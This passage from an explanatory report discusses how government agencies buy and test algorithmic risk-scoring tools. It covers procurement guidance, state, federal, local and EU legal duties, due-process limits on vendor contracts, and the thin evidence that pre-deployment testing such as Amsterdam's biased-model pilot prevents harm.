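The GovAI Coalition had grown to about 900 agencies by June 2026, and it does not let vendors serve on its procurement committee. It advises each member to find a volunteer on its staff to become its "AI Expert", who does not need to know much about AI at first (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The volunteer can run the process and keep asking for the counts, but the agency will still need to borrow someone to handle the statistics.

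States can help by reviewing purchases centrally. Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* covers a vendor's transparency, bias testing, security and training data during the purchase, and a separate plan covers deployment. A small agency benefits if state experts judge the answers, but only having to fill in the forms itself would add work without giving it any more expertise.

### Which rules apply

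Most of this advice is voluntary for an American state or county agency. Federal guidance on buying AI is written for federal agencies, though Kim and Kesari present it as a model that states can adapt. The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, has drafted contract terms for large language models, and EPIC (2026) and other groups were still commenting on the draft in August. Those terms would not cover a county's regression for scoring hotline calls, because they apply only to federal contracts and to language models.

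A state that accepts a federal grant has to follow its conditions. For the ten winners of the 2026 predictive analytics grants, those conditions include having a plan for monitoring the model.

Local rules can be stricter. A 2024 order by the mayor of Washington, DC, requires city agencies to write a report on how each AI tool they hope to use fits the city's values, such as safety, accountability and privacy. Under the city's handbook, any technology that uses data to make predictions may count as AI, which would include a simple risk model. But the handbook's examples of how to measure performance cover tasks such as summarizing documents and translating. The city is one of the grant winners, so it will need to work out its own test for a risk score.

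Kim and Kesari write that Colorado's AI Act requires reasonable care with high-risk systems. They also note federal attempts to restrict state AI rules. An agency should therefore have its lawyer confirm in writing which duties apply when it signs and which will begin during the contract.

The constitutional right to a fair procedure applies regardless of any AI law. Idaho's Medicaid program lost in court partly because participants could not use a publisher's scoring booklet in their appeals. A benefits agency should not sign a contract that prevents people from seeing the material they need to challenge a decision.

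The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation, as Kuehnert and colleagues note. A public benefits agency in the EU should ask the supplier to state in writing whether its product is high-risk and to provide the documentation before the acceptance test. The agency's lawyer should also check which of the act's duties already apply to the agency.

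### Do these measures work?

No published study appears to have compared agencies that used these clauses, tests or shared analysts with agencies that did not. Kuehnert and colleagues come closest, but they measured what vendors disclosed, not whether buyers chose better tools. The coalition's membership figures show only that its templates are popular. Kim and Kesari say that reviewing a purchase costs far less than a failure, but they don't show how many failures a review prevents.

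The case for testing is stronger, though it rests on a few examples. Los Angeles reportedly could not reproduce AURA's results and dropped the model before it scored a live case. Amsterdam found during a pilot that its model was biased and abandoned it. Both tests helped keep a doubtful tool out of regular use, though nobody can count the families this spared. But Amsterdam's pilot had already scored real applicants. A silent run would have kept those scores from staff until the city had checked them for bias.
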